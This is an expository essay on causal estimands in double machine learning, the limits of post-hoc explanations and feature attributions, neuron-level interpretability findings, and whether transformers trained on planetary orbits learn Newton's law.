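A weighted average may not be the average that people expect. Suppose that a population consists of two equal groups. A treatment raises the outcome by 1 in the first group, where half the people receive it, and by 3 in the second, where 10% receive it. Regressing residuals on residuals weights each group by π(1 − π), which is 0.25 in the first and 0.09 in the second:

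(0.25 × 1 + 0.09 × 3) / (0.25 + 0.09) = 1.53

The average effect is 2, and collecting more data would not bring the estimate any closer to it.

| Estimand | Relative weights of the groups | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect for everyone | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Average effect for people who received the treatment | 0.5 and 0.1 | 1.33 |
| Average effect for people who did not | 0.5 and 0.9 | 2.29 |
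| Residual-on-residual estimand | 0.25 and 0.09 | 1.53 |

*Quantifying the Internal Validity of Weighted Estimands* (2024) interprets such numbers as average effects in a subpopulation. Here, that subpopulation would consist of everyone in the first group and a random 36% of the second. Vansteelandt and Dukes compare it to a trial that mainly recruits people who could plausibly be either treated or untreated. Real trials often exclude patients whose treatment is already certain, so such a trial might well find an effect close to 1.53.

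The number therefore has a definite meaning, but it depends partly on whom the doctors treat. If they instead treated 10% of the first group and half of the second, the estimand would rise from 1.53 to 2.47, although the treatment would work exactly as before. The average effect of 2 would change if one group grew, but it does not depend on whom the doctors currently treat. By the standard that a parameter should keep its meaning from one study to the next, 1.53 is a weaker choice than 2. A meta-analysis that compared figures like 1.53 across hospitals could mistake differences in prescribing for differences in effect.

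Prescribing patterns can even change the sign of the weighted estimand. *Mats J Stensrud and Aaron L. Sarvet's contribution to the Discussion* (2022), a published comment on Vansteelandt and Dukes's paper, describes a treatment that helps half the population exactly as much as it harms the other half, so its average effect is zero. If the effects are 1 and −1 and the treatment probabilities are again 0.5 and 0.1, the weighted estimand is 0.47. Swapping the probabilities makes it −0.47.

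In the published version of their paper, Vansteelandt and Dukes (2022) respond to this kind of worry by saying that any single summary needs careful interpretation when effects vary greatly. They had also argued that an estimand has to depend on prescribing if it is to avoid extrapolating to people who almost never receive the treatment. This argument is stronger when such people are common. With 1,000 people in each group and equal noise, the standard error of the average effect is only 13% larger than that of the weighted effect. If 1% of the second group received the treatment, it would be 2.6 times that of the weighted effect, but the weighted estimand would then be 1.08 and would hardly describe the second group.

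### Aiming for the average effect

An analyst who wants the answer 2 can choose a different formula. Let m₁(X) and m₀(X) be the learned average outcomes with and without treatment. The average effect can be estimated as the average over all cases of

m₁(X) − m₀(X) + D(Y − m₁(X))/π(X) − (1 − D)(Y − m₀(X))/(1 − π(X))

The first two terms predict each person's effect, and the other terms use the residuals to correct those predictions. Errors in the learned outcomes and in π again matter mainly through their product. Rare treatments cause trouble because the residuals are divided by π(X) and 1 − π(X), so one treated person may have to stand in for a hundred others.

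Ahrens and colleagues tested the formula on data simulated from 9,915 American households. They estimated the average effect on household wealth of being eligible for a 401(k), a type of retirement savings plan. The true effect was about $6,889. They used random forests as the learner in every case.

| Method | Average error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcomes only, with cross-fitting | $595 | 83% |
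| Weighting by π only, with cross-fitting | $756 | 85% |
| Combined formula, no cross-fitting | $142 | 91% |
| Combined formula, with cross-fitting | $47 | 94.5% |

The same black box can give a poor or a good estimate, depending on the formula that uses it. *Rate doubly robust estimation for weighted average treatment effects* (2025) treats the average effect and the weighted average of 1.53 as members of one family, in which the analyst chooses the weights. That choice should depend on the decision being made. A ministry that plans to treat everyone who is currently untreated needs 2.29, while doctors unsure about borderline patients may find 1.53 more useful.

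### A summary is not a mechanism

None of these averages explains why the treatment works better in the second group. Researchers can combine a recovery rate from an epidemic model with a new contact rate to forecast an epidemic that nobody has observed, but they cannot use an average effect of 2 in this way to predict what would happen at twice the dose or in a town where everyone belongs to the second group. The group effects of 1 and 3 would help with the town, but estimating separate effects for many small groups takes far more data. Vansteelandt and Dukes think a summary is often the most that researchers can learn with reasonable precision.

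Defining the estimand first does not make it independent of models either. Reid summarizes a comment by Didelez that models used only as tools may still affect what an estimand means. For example, the weights behind 1.53 come from a constant-effect model that few people would have chosen to describe these two groups.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate a parameter correctly without black boxes, even when part of the model is wrong. Reid describes an example by Battey and Cox with pairs of patients, one treated and one not, whose survival times are random with rates λψ and λ/ψ. Each pair has its own λ, and ψ measures the treatment effect. The ratio of the two survival times does not depend on λ, and an analyst who assumes the wrong distribution for the λs still recovers the right ψ in large samples. This works because of the model's symmetry, so the rest of the model must be correct.

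### Assumptions that data cannot check

*Chaohua Dong, Jiti Gao and Oliver Linton's contribution to the Discussion* joked that the title "Assumption-lean inference" was self-fulfilling, because the paper makes almost no meaningful assumptions. That is fair for describing how treatment and outcome are associated, but a causal interpretation needs much more. *Rate doubly robust estimation for weighted average treatment effects* lists the usual requirements: people with the same X must be comparable whether or not they received the treatment, everyone must have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated, the treatment must come in only one version, and one person's treatment must not affect another's outcome. Vaccines, for instance, violate the last requirement. *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning* (2024) calls the causal interpretation of the partially linear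 coefficient only "weakly causal" when the requirements hold but effects vary.

Suppose a drug does nothing, half the patients are severely ill, and nobody recorded severity. Doctors give the drug to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, and severe cases score 10 points worse. Treated patients will score 6 points worse on average than untreated ones. More data and better learners would only narrow the confidence interval around −6. *Long Story Short* (2021) distinguishes the "long" parameter, which accounts for the hidden variable and is zero here, from the "short" one, which can be estimated from the data. Analysts can calculate how strong a hidden variable would have to be to overturn a result, but they need knowledge of the subject to judge whether such a variable is likely.

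Berk and colleagues are more cautious than the advocates of double machine learning about causal claims from observational data. They do not interpret their own regression on arrests causally. But they note that in a randomized experiment, the treatment coefficient equals the average effect even if the rest of the regression is wrong.

### Whether the learners are good enough

The remaining assumption is that the learners' errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4). According to Ahrens and colleagues, no known method can achieve this rate for a function of many inputs without some simplifying structure. The lasso can if only a few inputs matter, and neural networks can if the function is smooth enough or built from simpler parts. These guarantees often do not cover the default settings of standard software, and the errors of random forests with common settings may shrink too slowly. An analyst who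 uses a black box therefore does not need to choose a formula for h, but must still assume that h is simple in some way.

The estimate can depend heavily on the learner, as the Mechanical Turk data show. Ahrens and colleagues had 258,352 observations and used a language model to convert the task descriptions into numbers. Their estimates of θ from 12 different learners ranged from −3.9 to 2.1. A 10% rise in pay would cut the waiting time by almost a third under the lowest estimate and lengthen it by more than a fifth under the highest. The range exaggerates the disagreement, because both extreme estimates came from neural networks and had standard errors above 3. But standard errors that large also mean that an analyst who used only one of these networks would have learned almost nothing about θ, even with so many observations.

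Cross-fitting produces predictions for cases not used in fitting, and these can be used to compare the learners. Three versions of boosted trees explained about 85% of the variation in waiting times and 74% in pay, while the neural networks explained less than 4% and 22%, respectively. The boosted trees gave estimates between −0.04 and −0.06, and a weighted combination of all 12 learners gave −0.054, with a standard error of 0.020. By that estimate, a 10% rise in pay shortens the wait by only about 0.5%.

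Breiman's test of predictive accuracy is therefore useful for the parts of the model that nobody needs to interpret. It can rank learners, but it can't show that the best one is good enough. The 15% of variation in waiting times that the boosted trees left unexplained could be pure noise, or it could include effects of the task descriptions, which would bias the estimate if the same aspects of the descriptions also influence pay.

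## Explaining a black box after it has been fitted

Double machine learning uses black boxes to estimate a quantity that the analyst chose beforehand, and nobody has to know how they work. Post-hoc explanation methods instead describe how a fitted model behaves, for example which inputs its predictions depend on most. People use these descriptions to check a model before relying on it and, more controversially, to learn about the phenomenon being modelled.

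### Three common methods

Permutation importance is the increase in a model's error when the analyst shuffles one input's values among the test cases. Breiman used it to rank the hepatitis variables in his forest.

Laura's line for the school grades has a slope of 0.77 and a mean squared error of 16. Shuffling the Portuguese grades gives each pupil someone else's. If those grades have a standard deviation of 3, the squared difference between two random pupils' grades averages 2 × 3² = 18, so the mean squared error rises by 0.77² × 18, from 16 to 26.7. If Laura had no Portuguese grades and predicted the average for everyone, her error would be 21.3. Shuffling raises the error more because the model still relies on the grades, which are now wrong. The measure therefore indicates how heavily this model depends on an input, and it can be much larger than the accuracy an analyst would lose without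 that input.

A partial dependence plot shows how predictions change with one input. Laura would set every pupil's Portuguese grade to 10, leave the other inputs alone, and average the model's predictions. She would repeat this for 11, 12 and so on. A conditional partial dependence plot averages the predictions for each grade only over the pupils who have that grade.

The two plots can differ even for a simple regression, like the earlier one with Portuguese grades and past class failures. The ordinary plot has a slope of 0.57, because the number of failures stays fixed as the grade changes. The conditional plot has a slope of 0.77, because pupils with better grades also have fewer failures.

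Shapley values divide a single prediction among the inputs. The method comes from game theory, where it divides winnings among players who cooperate. The analyst starts from the average prediction, reveals the case's inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. An input's credit is the average of the changes it produces over all possible orders. The credits add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

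To compute an expected prediction, the analyst has to fill in the inputs not yet revealed, and can do so in two ways. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal and average 0, and that the model's prediction is x₁. For a case where both are 2, the prediction is 2. If x₂ is revealed first, the marginal version fills in x₁ with values from the whole data set, so the expected prediction remains 0. The conditional version uses only values of x₁ that occur with x₂ = 2, so the expected prediction rises to 2.

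| Version | Order | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | x₁ first | 2 | 0 |
| Marginal | x₂ first | 2 | 0 |
| **Marginal** | **average** | **2** | **0** |
| Conditional | x₁ first | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional | x₂ first | 0 | 2 |
| **Conditional** | **average** | **1** | **1** |

The marginal credits describe the model's formula, which ignores x₂. The conditional credits describe how informative each input is, and both inputs are equally informative. A second model that used only x₂ would make the same prediction for every real case. Its marginal credits would be 0 and 2, but its conditional credits would still be 1 and 1.

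### Auditing a model and learning about the phenomenon

Freiesleben and colleagues think that many disputes about these methods arise because people confuse two goals. An auditor wants to know about the model, for instance whether a lender's model uses an applicant's sex. The marginal version suits the auditor, because the conditional one could credit an input that the model ignores. A scientist wants to know about the phenomenon, so predictions for pupils who could not exist are irrelevant. The auditor approaches the model sceptically and compares it with known facts or legal standards. The scientist has to trust the model before learning from it, so the audit should come first.

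Their argument that a scientist can learn from a network with meaningless weights runs roughly as follows:

1. The predictor with the lowest possible expected squared error gives the true average outcome for every combination of inputs.
2. Those averages are a feature of the phenomenon, whatever model anyone fits.
3. An accurate network makes nearly the same predictions as this best predictor.
4. A scientist can therefore use the network to approximate any quantity that she could compute from the best predictor, as long as small changes in the predictor change the quantity only slightly.

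On this view, only the network as a whole represents the phenomenon. They call a method that extracts such a quantity a descriptor. A valid descriptor has to start from a question about the phenomenon. The scientist writes the question as a formula, checks that the best predictor could answer it, designs the calculation, carries it out with the available data, and estimates the uncertainty.

Laura asks what mathematics grade to expect from pupils with a given Portuguese grade. Her network predicts from all the inputs, so she averages its predictions over the pupils with each Portuguese grade to get the conditional partial dependence plot. Because some grades have very few pupils, she adds six copies of the data with the Portuguese grades shifted up or down by one, two or three points. She reasons that teachers grade inconsistently and pupils have good and bad days. The resulting curve rises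 clearly only between Portuguese grades of about 8 and 17. Outside that range the confidence intervals are wide, mostly because the network is uncertain there.

The shifted copies partly bring back the problem that the conditional plot was meant to avoid. A pupil whose grade Laura has raised by three points keeps the class failures of a weaker pupil. With the coefficients from the regression example and a standard deviation of 3, the shifting would lower the slope from 0.77 to about 0.71.

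Her confidence intervals also depend on the learning algorithm being right on average over repeated training sets, an assumption that Freiesleben and colleagues call strong and untestable. Her plot simply averages predictions, without the correction for prediction errors that double machine learning makes.

Laura hardly needs a network for this question, since she could take the pupils who received each Portuguese grade and average their actual mathematics grades. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend their approach mainly when inputs are easy to collect and outcomes are not. For example, a school authority might have full records for thousands of younger pupils who have not yet taken the mathematics examination.

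The descriptors show associations, and interpreting them causally requires further assumptions. If only past failures influenced both grades, the effect of improving a pupil's Portuguese would be 0.57, the slope of the ordinary plot. So a plot that averages over unrealistic pupils can be the right one for a causal question, provided the network predicts accurately for such pupils.

### Do single neurons represent anything?

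Freiesleben and colleagues call it hopeless to learn about the world from single parts of a network, partly because one node in an image network responded to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Research published in 2026 suggests that their claim is too strong.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped produce evidence that the deep layers of an early image network were arbitrary mixtures of concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata blames that appearance mostly on the network's architecture and on weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a network of the same size, trained on the same data, with ordinary improvements to the architecture. A well-known neuron that responded to both cats and cars turned out to detect a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes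 a report in MIT Technology Review.

Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Many neurons that seem to mix topics started with one and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The 90% estimate depends on how weak an activation the analyst counts and on what qualifies as one job. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

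In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap examined both what activates a model's neurons and what those neurons contribute to its output. One neuron is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though it may still contribute different concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

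A stricter test of a neuron's description is whether it predicts the neuron's behaviour. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model used the descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, though this was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. The researchers then replaced a neuron with a word-by-word simulation based on its description, considering only strong activations. This repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible repair of this kind could. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

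The evidence for using neurons as the unit of explanation is mixed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as the learned features that researchers had been using instead. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons. AlexNet's age may explain the difference, if Cammarata is right about architecture. The studies also apply different tests. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that a unit can be active for a coherent set of inputs without having a single causal role, so figures such as 90%, 1% and 95% do not confirm one another.

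Being able to interpret individual neurons is also not enough to understand a whole network. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their loss within 2.9% of normal. The smallest model in the Gemma 3 family needs about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, quoted in *Media Monitor*, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

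Even a neuron with a single clear function is not a scientifically meaningful parameter. The model computes a new activation for each input, whereas a recovery rate is one number that describes a disease. The "John" neuron's activation also has no unit of measurement. In these language models, an analyst could double a neuron's activation by doubling one set of its incoming weights, then halve its outgoing weights, without changing any prediction. An activation of 4 therefore does not represent twice as much of anything in the world as an activation of 2.

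*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives an example in which the strength of an activation pattern does not measure an amount. Hewitt found a single pattern that made a language model perform four different tasks when added to the model's internal state at four different strengths. He searched for this pattern deliberately, and it involves many neurons, so it does not show that single neurons normally behave this way.

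These results concern images and text, where people can recognize at a glance what a neuron responds to. A neuron in a network for gene activity might respond to a pattern that no biologist has a name for. Freiesleben and colleagues' positive argument holds whether or not the neurons are readable, because it depends only on the network's predictions.

### Rudin's case against explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use readable models instead of black boxes with explanations attached. She defines an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. A perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary, so every explanation is wrong for some cases. If an explanation is right for 90% of defendants, a particular defendant cannot know whether he is among the other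 10%.

An explanation can also match a model's predictions well but misdescribe how the model makes them. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not use race. If so, the coefficient for race could have absorbed part of the nonlinear effect of another input, as the useless treatment's coefficient did in the last section.

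Other explanations leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

Two of Rudin's objections concern the use of COMPAS in court. The score does not account for how serious the current crime is, and a judge who cannot see inside it may not realize this. It also requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. A list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. These are good reasons to replace COMPAS, but they have little to do with neural networks.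 She notes that COMPAS would probably be readable if the company published it, and clerks would make as many typing errors with a readable model that needed 130 inputs.

Rudin's main argument does not apply to every post-hoc method. A partial dependence plot summarizes the model rather than replacing it, and a summary, such as an average income, can be exactly right without being complete. She suggests the name "summaries of predictions", which would remove much of the confusion. But a summary is not enough for a defendant who wants to know why the model classed him as dangerous.

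Explanations can still be useful in an audit. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on images from a certain type of machine. She writes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this.

Freiesleben and colleagues reply that scientists cannot always wait for a readable model. If the phenomenon is complicated and little studied, nobody may know how to build a readable model that is also accurate, and analyzing a black box may be the only option. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because mistakes have different consequences in research and in criminal sentencing. A researcher who misreads a plot can discover the mistake in the next study, but a similar mistake in sentencing may keep someone in prison longer.

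### What feature attributions cannot establish

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more precise result about Shapley values and similar methods. People often use feature attributions to answer what-if questions, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chances of a loan. The theorem covers methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction. If the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, each input's attribution must also depend only on its own curve.

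The difficulty appears even in a model with one input. Suppose a lender approves half of all applicants, and the chance of approval rises with age until 45 and then falls, with a value of 70% at both 40 and 50. Age receives a credit of +20 percentage points at both ages, although being a year older would help the 40-year-old and hurt the 50-year-old.

The theorem extends this to comparisons between models. For any two ways a model might behave near a particular case, for example rising or falling with income, a flexible class such as neural networks contains a model of each kind with exactly the same attribution. This is possible because changing the predictions for people far from the case changes the average without affecting behaviour near it. In the worst case, therefore, no rule can tell the two kinds apart from the attribution alone any better than guessing. If a rule identifies every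 rising model correctly with probability p, it identifies some falling models correctly with probability at most 1 − p.

A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. They trained ten networks on each and compared the attributions for 20 test cases with how the prediction changed when they changed one input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP, the best-known implementation of Shapley values, did little better than random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the prediction. On tabular data, simpler methods such as the model's slope at the test case could do better. On images, every method they tried did about as well as guessing.

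The attributions can be correct despite this result. For example, +20 points correctly measures how much age accounts for this applicant's departure from the average. But researchers make the mistake of using attributions to answer other questions. In one study of clinical trials, researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a measure of patient survival. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the input many times and recording the predictions. That is also a post-hoc method, so their theorem is a reason to choose a method that fits the question, not a general reason to avoid black boxes.

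*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a limit on ranking inputs by importance, in a proof checked by the software Lean. When inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable between equally good models, and complete, meaning that it decides between every pair of inputs. With the two identical inputs above, one model may use only x₁ and an equally accurate model only x₂. A faithful ranking must then change from one model to the other, so a stable ranking has to either misdescribe a model or declare a tie. Averaging over many models gives the tie, which is usually the right answer for a scientist. Efron's forests predicted well even after he removed the genes they relied on most, which suggests that such ties may often be needed.

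The same limit applies to readable models. The lasso often keeps one of two correlated inputs and sets the other's coefficient to zero, although a slightly different sample might have reversed the choice.

### The pneumonia study

The best-known case for models interpretable by design is a 2015 study of pneumonia patients by Rich Caruana and colleagues. They fitted a GAM with some terms for pairs of inputs to predict each patient's risk of death, which could help a hospital decide whom to admit. In the fitted model, having asthma lowered the predicted risk.

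The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their risk below that of other patients. A model that used this pattern would score better on a test set from the same hospitals, but a hospital that sent asthma patients home because of their low predicted risk would take away the treatment that had lowered their risk. Researchers in the 1990s had found the same pattern in a set of readable rules learned from the data. They decided against using a more accurate neural network on patients because it might contain similar patterns that nobody could see.

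A partial dependence plot for asthma could also have shown the pattern in the network, if someone had thought to draw it. But the plot might have missed the pattern. If asthma lowered the predicted risk by five points for half the patients and raised it by five points for the other half, the effects would cancel and the plot would be flat. In a GAM, the plots are the whole model, so an expert who looks through all of them has seen everything that affects a prediction. This makes them more faithful to the model than partial dependence plots are to a network, though the advantage shrinks when the model has hundreds of inputs.

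Doctors can also correct a GAM directly by setting the term for asthma to zero. Deleting asthma from the data and fitting again would be less safe, because the new model could reproduce the same effect through related inputs such as wheezing. Doctors still have to judge whether zero is the right value, which the data cannot show because the records contain few patients with asthma who received ordinary care. Zero means that asthma makes no difference to risk, but such patients may well be at higher risk than others. Correcting a neural network is harder, because the relevant information may be spread over many neurons, as Shone and Dunlap's results on facts suggest.

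### Correlated inputs, uncertainty and types of data

A GAM's curves are faithful to the model, but correlated inputs can make them misleading about the phenomenon. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, these two models make identical predictions:

prediction = x₁ + 0 · x₂

prediction = 3x₁ − 2x₂

Someone reading the second model would conclude that x₂ lowers the outcome. Real inputs are rarely identical, but with a correlation of 0.95 the data may barely distinguish the two models. The penalty for wiggliness does not help, because all these curves are straight lines. An analyst should check which inputs are correlated before interpreting any single curve, and may do better to interpret the sum of the curves for a correlated group. The conditional Shapley values would be the same for both models, so in that respect they avoid the problem.

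Readable models have a clearer advantage in measuring uncertainty. Standard software draws confidence bands around a GAM's curves, though the bands rely on the effects being additive. For a black box, an analyst usually has to refit the model many times, as Laura did, and may still miss errors that all the fitted models share. If the analyst chooses a summary in advance, however, such as an average treatment effect, double machine learning can give valid intervals for it.

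Choosing a readable form in advance also fixes what its parameters mean, but the form may still be wrong. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, gives the example of a model of how people value lotteries. The model values an equal chance of winning $100 or nothing at (0.5 × 100^α)^(1/α) dollars. That is $50 when α is 1 and $25 when α is 0.5, so a lower α means more aversion to risk. If people misjudge the probabilities, the formula is wrong, and the estimate of α will partly reflect the misjudgement. A random forest could learn the pattern without a preset formula, but an economist would then have to work out what it had learned.

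This choice is most available with tabular data, since GAMs do not suit images, sound or text. Rudin argues that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for instance by having them compare a new picture with known examples. Freiesleben and colleagues' method is also hard to apply to images, sound and text, because scientists ask about objects and words, while the network's inputs are pixels and sound frequencies. Someone must first translate between these concepts and the inputs, and neurons that people can interpret might provide part of that translation.

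## Whether an accurate network has learned the underlying law

A network that predicts accurately may have learned the law behind its data, even if nobody can read that law from its weights. It may instead have found another way to predict. Planetary motion is a convenient test because physicists know the law and astronomers once predicted orbits well without it.

### Kepler and Newton

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses with the Sun at one focus. He also found that a planet's period T and the size of its orbit a (half the longest diameter of the ellipse) are related by

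T² = k · a³

with the same k for every planet. If T is in years and a is in astronomical units (AU), the distance from the Earth to the Sun, k is 1. Isaac Newton later derived the same orbits from his law of gravitation. For a planet much lighter than its star, his theory gives

T² = 4π²a³/(GM)

where M is the star's mass. For the planets of the Sun, the two formulas make the same predictions, apart from small effects of the planets' pull on one another. But only Newton's says what k depends on. If a star has twice the Sun's mass, an orbit of the same size takes less time by a factor of √2, so a planet at the Earth's distance would have a year of 258 days. Someone with only Kepler's formula would have to observe a planet of that star before predicting any of the others.

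### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits, as Kepler did, has also learned Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. The network had 109 million weights and learned to predict each planet's next position from earlier positions, at intervals of a week or six months.

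One step ahead, the forecasts' mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of predicting that no planet moves. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Because the stars' masses varied tenfold, orbits of the same size could differ in period by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The network therefore had to estimate the strength of the star's pull from the first part of each path. But it could do this in Kepler's way, by estimating a separate k for each system, so its accuracy does not show that it uses Newton's law.

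### The inductive bias probe

In their main test, Vafa and colleagues examine how a network generalizes from a few examples of a new task. They call the test an inductive bias probe, because a learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when many fit the data.

Their simplest case is a walker on a line of five positions who starts at position 1 and can step left, step right or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. A network that keeps track of the position should treat them alike in any task that depends only on where the walker is. The researchers first trained networks to predict the walker's next move. They then labelled each position 0 or 1 at random, trained a copy of the network further on 100 labelled sequences, and recorded its predictions for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets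 of labels and computed two measures:

respecting state = chance of the same prediction, given the same position

distinguishing state = 1 − chance of the same prediction, given different positions

Both measures are needed, because a network that always predicts 0 scores perfectly on the first and fails the second. After rescaling, a score of 0 means the network did no better than an uninformative model, and 1 is perfect. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, even though the next move it rated most likely was always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

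Results for the board game Othello suggest that a network may instead keep the information needed to predict a legal move and lose some other information about the board. A transformer trained on 20 million games ranked a legal move first 99.9% of the time. It scored 0.70 for respecting boards and 0.62 for distinguishing them, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for a transformer without this training. The trained network was especially likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same next moves.

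For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These are continuous quantities, so two orbits can be more or less similar. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the state, and trained a copy of the network on each. They measured how similarly the copies treat two orbits x and x′ by

−average over the copies of [prediction for x − prediction for x′]²

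and compared this with the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input. The two agreed poorly. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

### The force test

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet. They supplied 1% of the true forces for the planets of our own solar system, and the network predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

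The researchers also trained the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They then ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits the data, on five samples of 1,000 predictions each. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The searches returned five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and three omitted the distance r. The same search found the true law every time when run on the oracle's predictions.

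Vafa and colleagues write that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the network missed the true law. The five samples were drawn at random from a single set of predictions, made by one network with fixed weights. If no short formula fits those predictions well, the search will fit chance features of each sample and return different formulas, even though the network has not changed.

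The force on a planet is also not identifiable from its path alone. A planet twice as heavy feels twice the force, but it also needs twice the force to follow the same orbit. The planets' masses in the simulations ranged over a factor of 10,000, so the same path could correspond to very different forces. The oracle did not have this problem because it was given the masses.

Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true values from each test system in the training data, so the network had to predict only the effect of distance. Two other results are more convincing. In the test on our own solar system, they divided each planet's forces by the largest of those forces, which removes the planet's mass, and the network still failed. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the two paths determine both masses. The search then returned F ∝ m₁/exp(r),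 which is also wrong.

### Leading a network to represent forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to three choices Vafa and colleagues made in setting up the network.

The first concerns how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU wide, and treated the bins like words in a language. Every bin starts with a random list of 768 numbers, so neighbouring bins are initially as unrelated as distant ones, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. The best weighted sum of the 768 numbers that Liu and colleagues could find explained 86% of the variation in the coordinate. For bins spread evenly from −50 to 50 AU, that leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. Without an accurate position, the network cannot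 calculate a distance or a force.

In smaller experiments with simple waves, the unexplained share of the variation was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. But a poor map cannot be the whole explanation, because Vafa and colleagues' network predicted positions far more precisely than 11 AU, so it must have encoded them in some form that a weighted sum does not recover.

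To remedy this, Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then build up when the network uses its own forecasts as inputs, and simulated planets soon fall into the star or fly away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network much more robust. With a suitable amount of noise, it predicted better than the version with bins at every training set size they tried.

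The network still did not represent forces well until they made a third change, which was to limit how far back it could look. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws imply that

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

A network that receives only the last two positions has to calculate something equivalent to the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass, but one that receives a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues measured how much of the variation in different quantities a weighted sum of the networks' internal activity could explain.

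| Positions available | Force | Size and shape of the ellipse | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% | higher |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% | lower |

The network that used more past positions made better forecasts because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. An analyst who chose between the networks by predictive accuracy, as Breiman recommended, would have chosen the one that fitted Kepler's ellipses over the one that calculated Newton's force.

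Recovering a quantity from a network's activity does not show that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues designed their probe partly to avoid this weakness. The 90% figures in the table are also a reason for caution, since they show that much of the information about forces can be recovered even from a network that seems to work with ellipses.

### Whether the remedies supply the physics

Liu and colleagues describe their three changes as minimal assumptions that require little knowledge of the law. That is fair for the first two, because nearby points are related in most physical problems and adding noise is a general technique for making forecasts stable.

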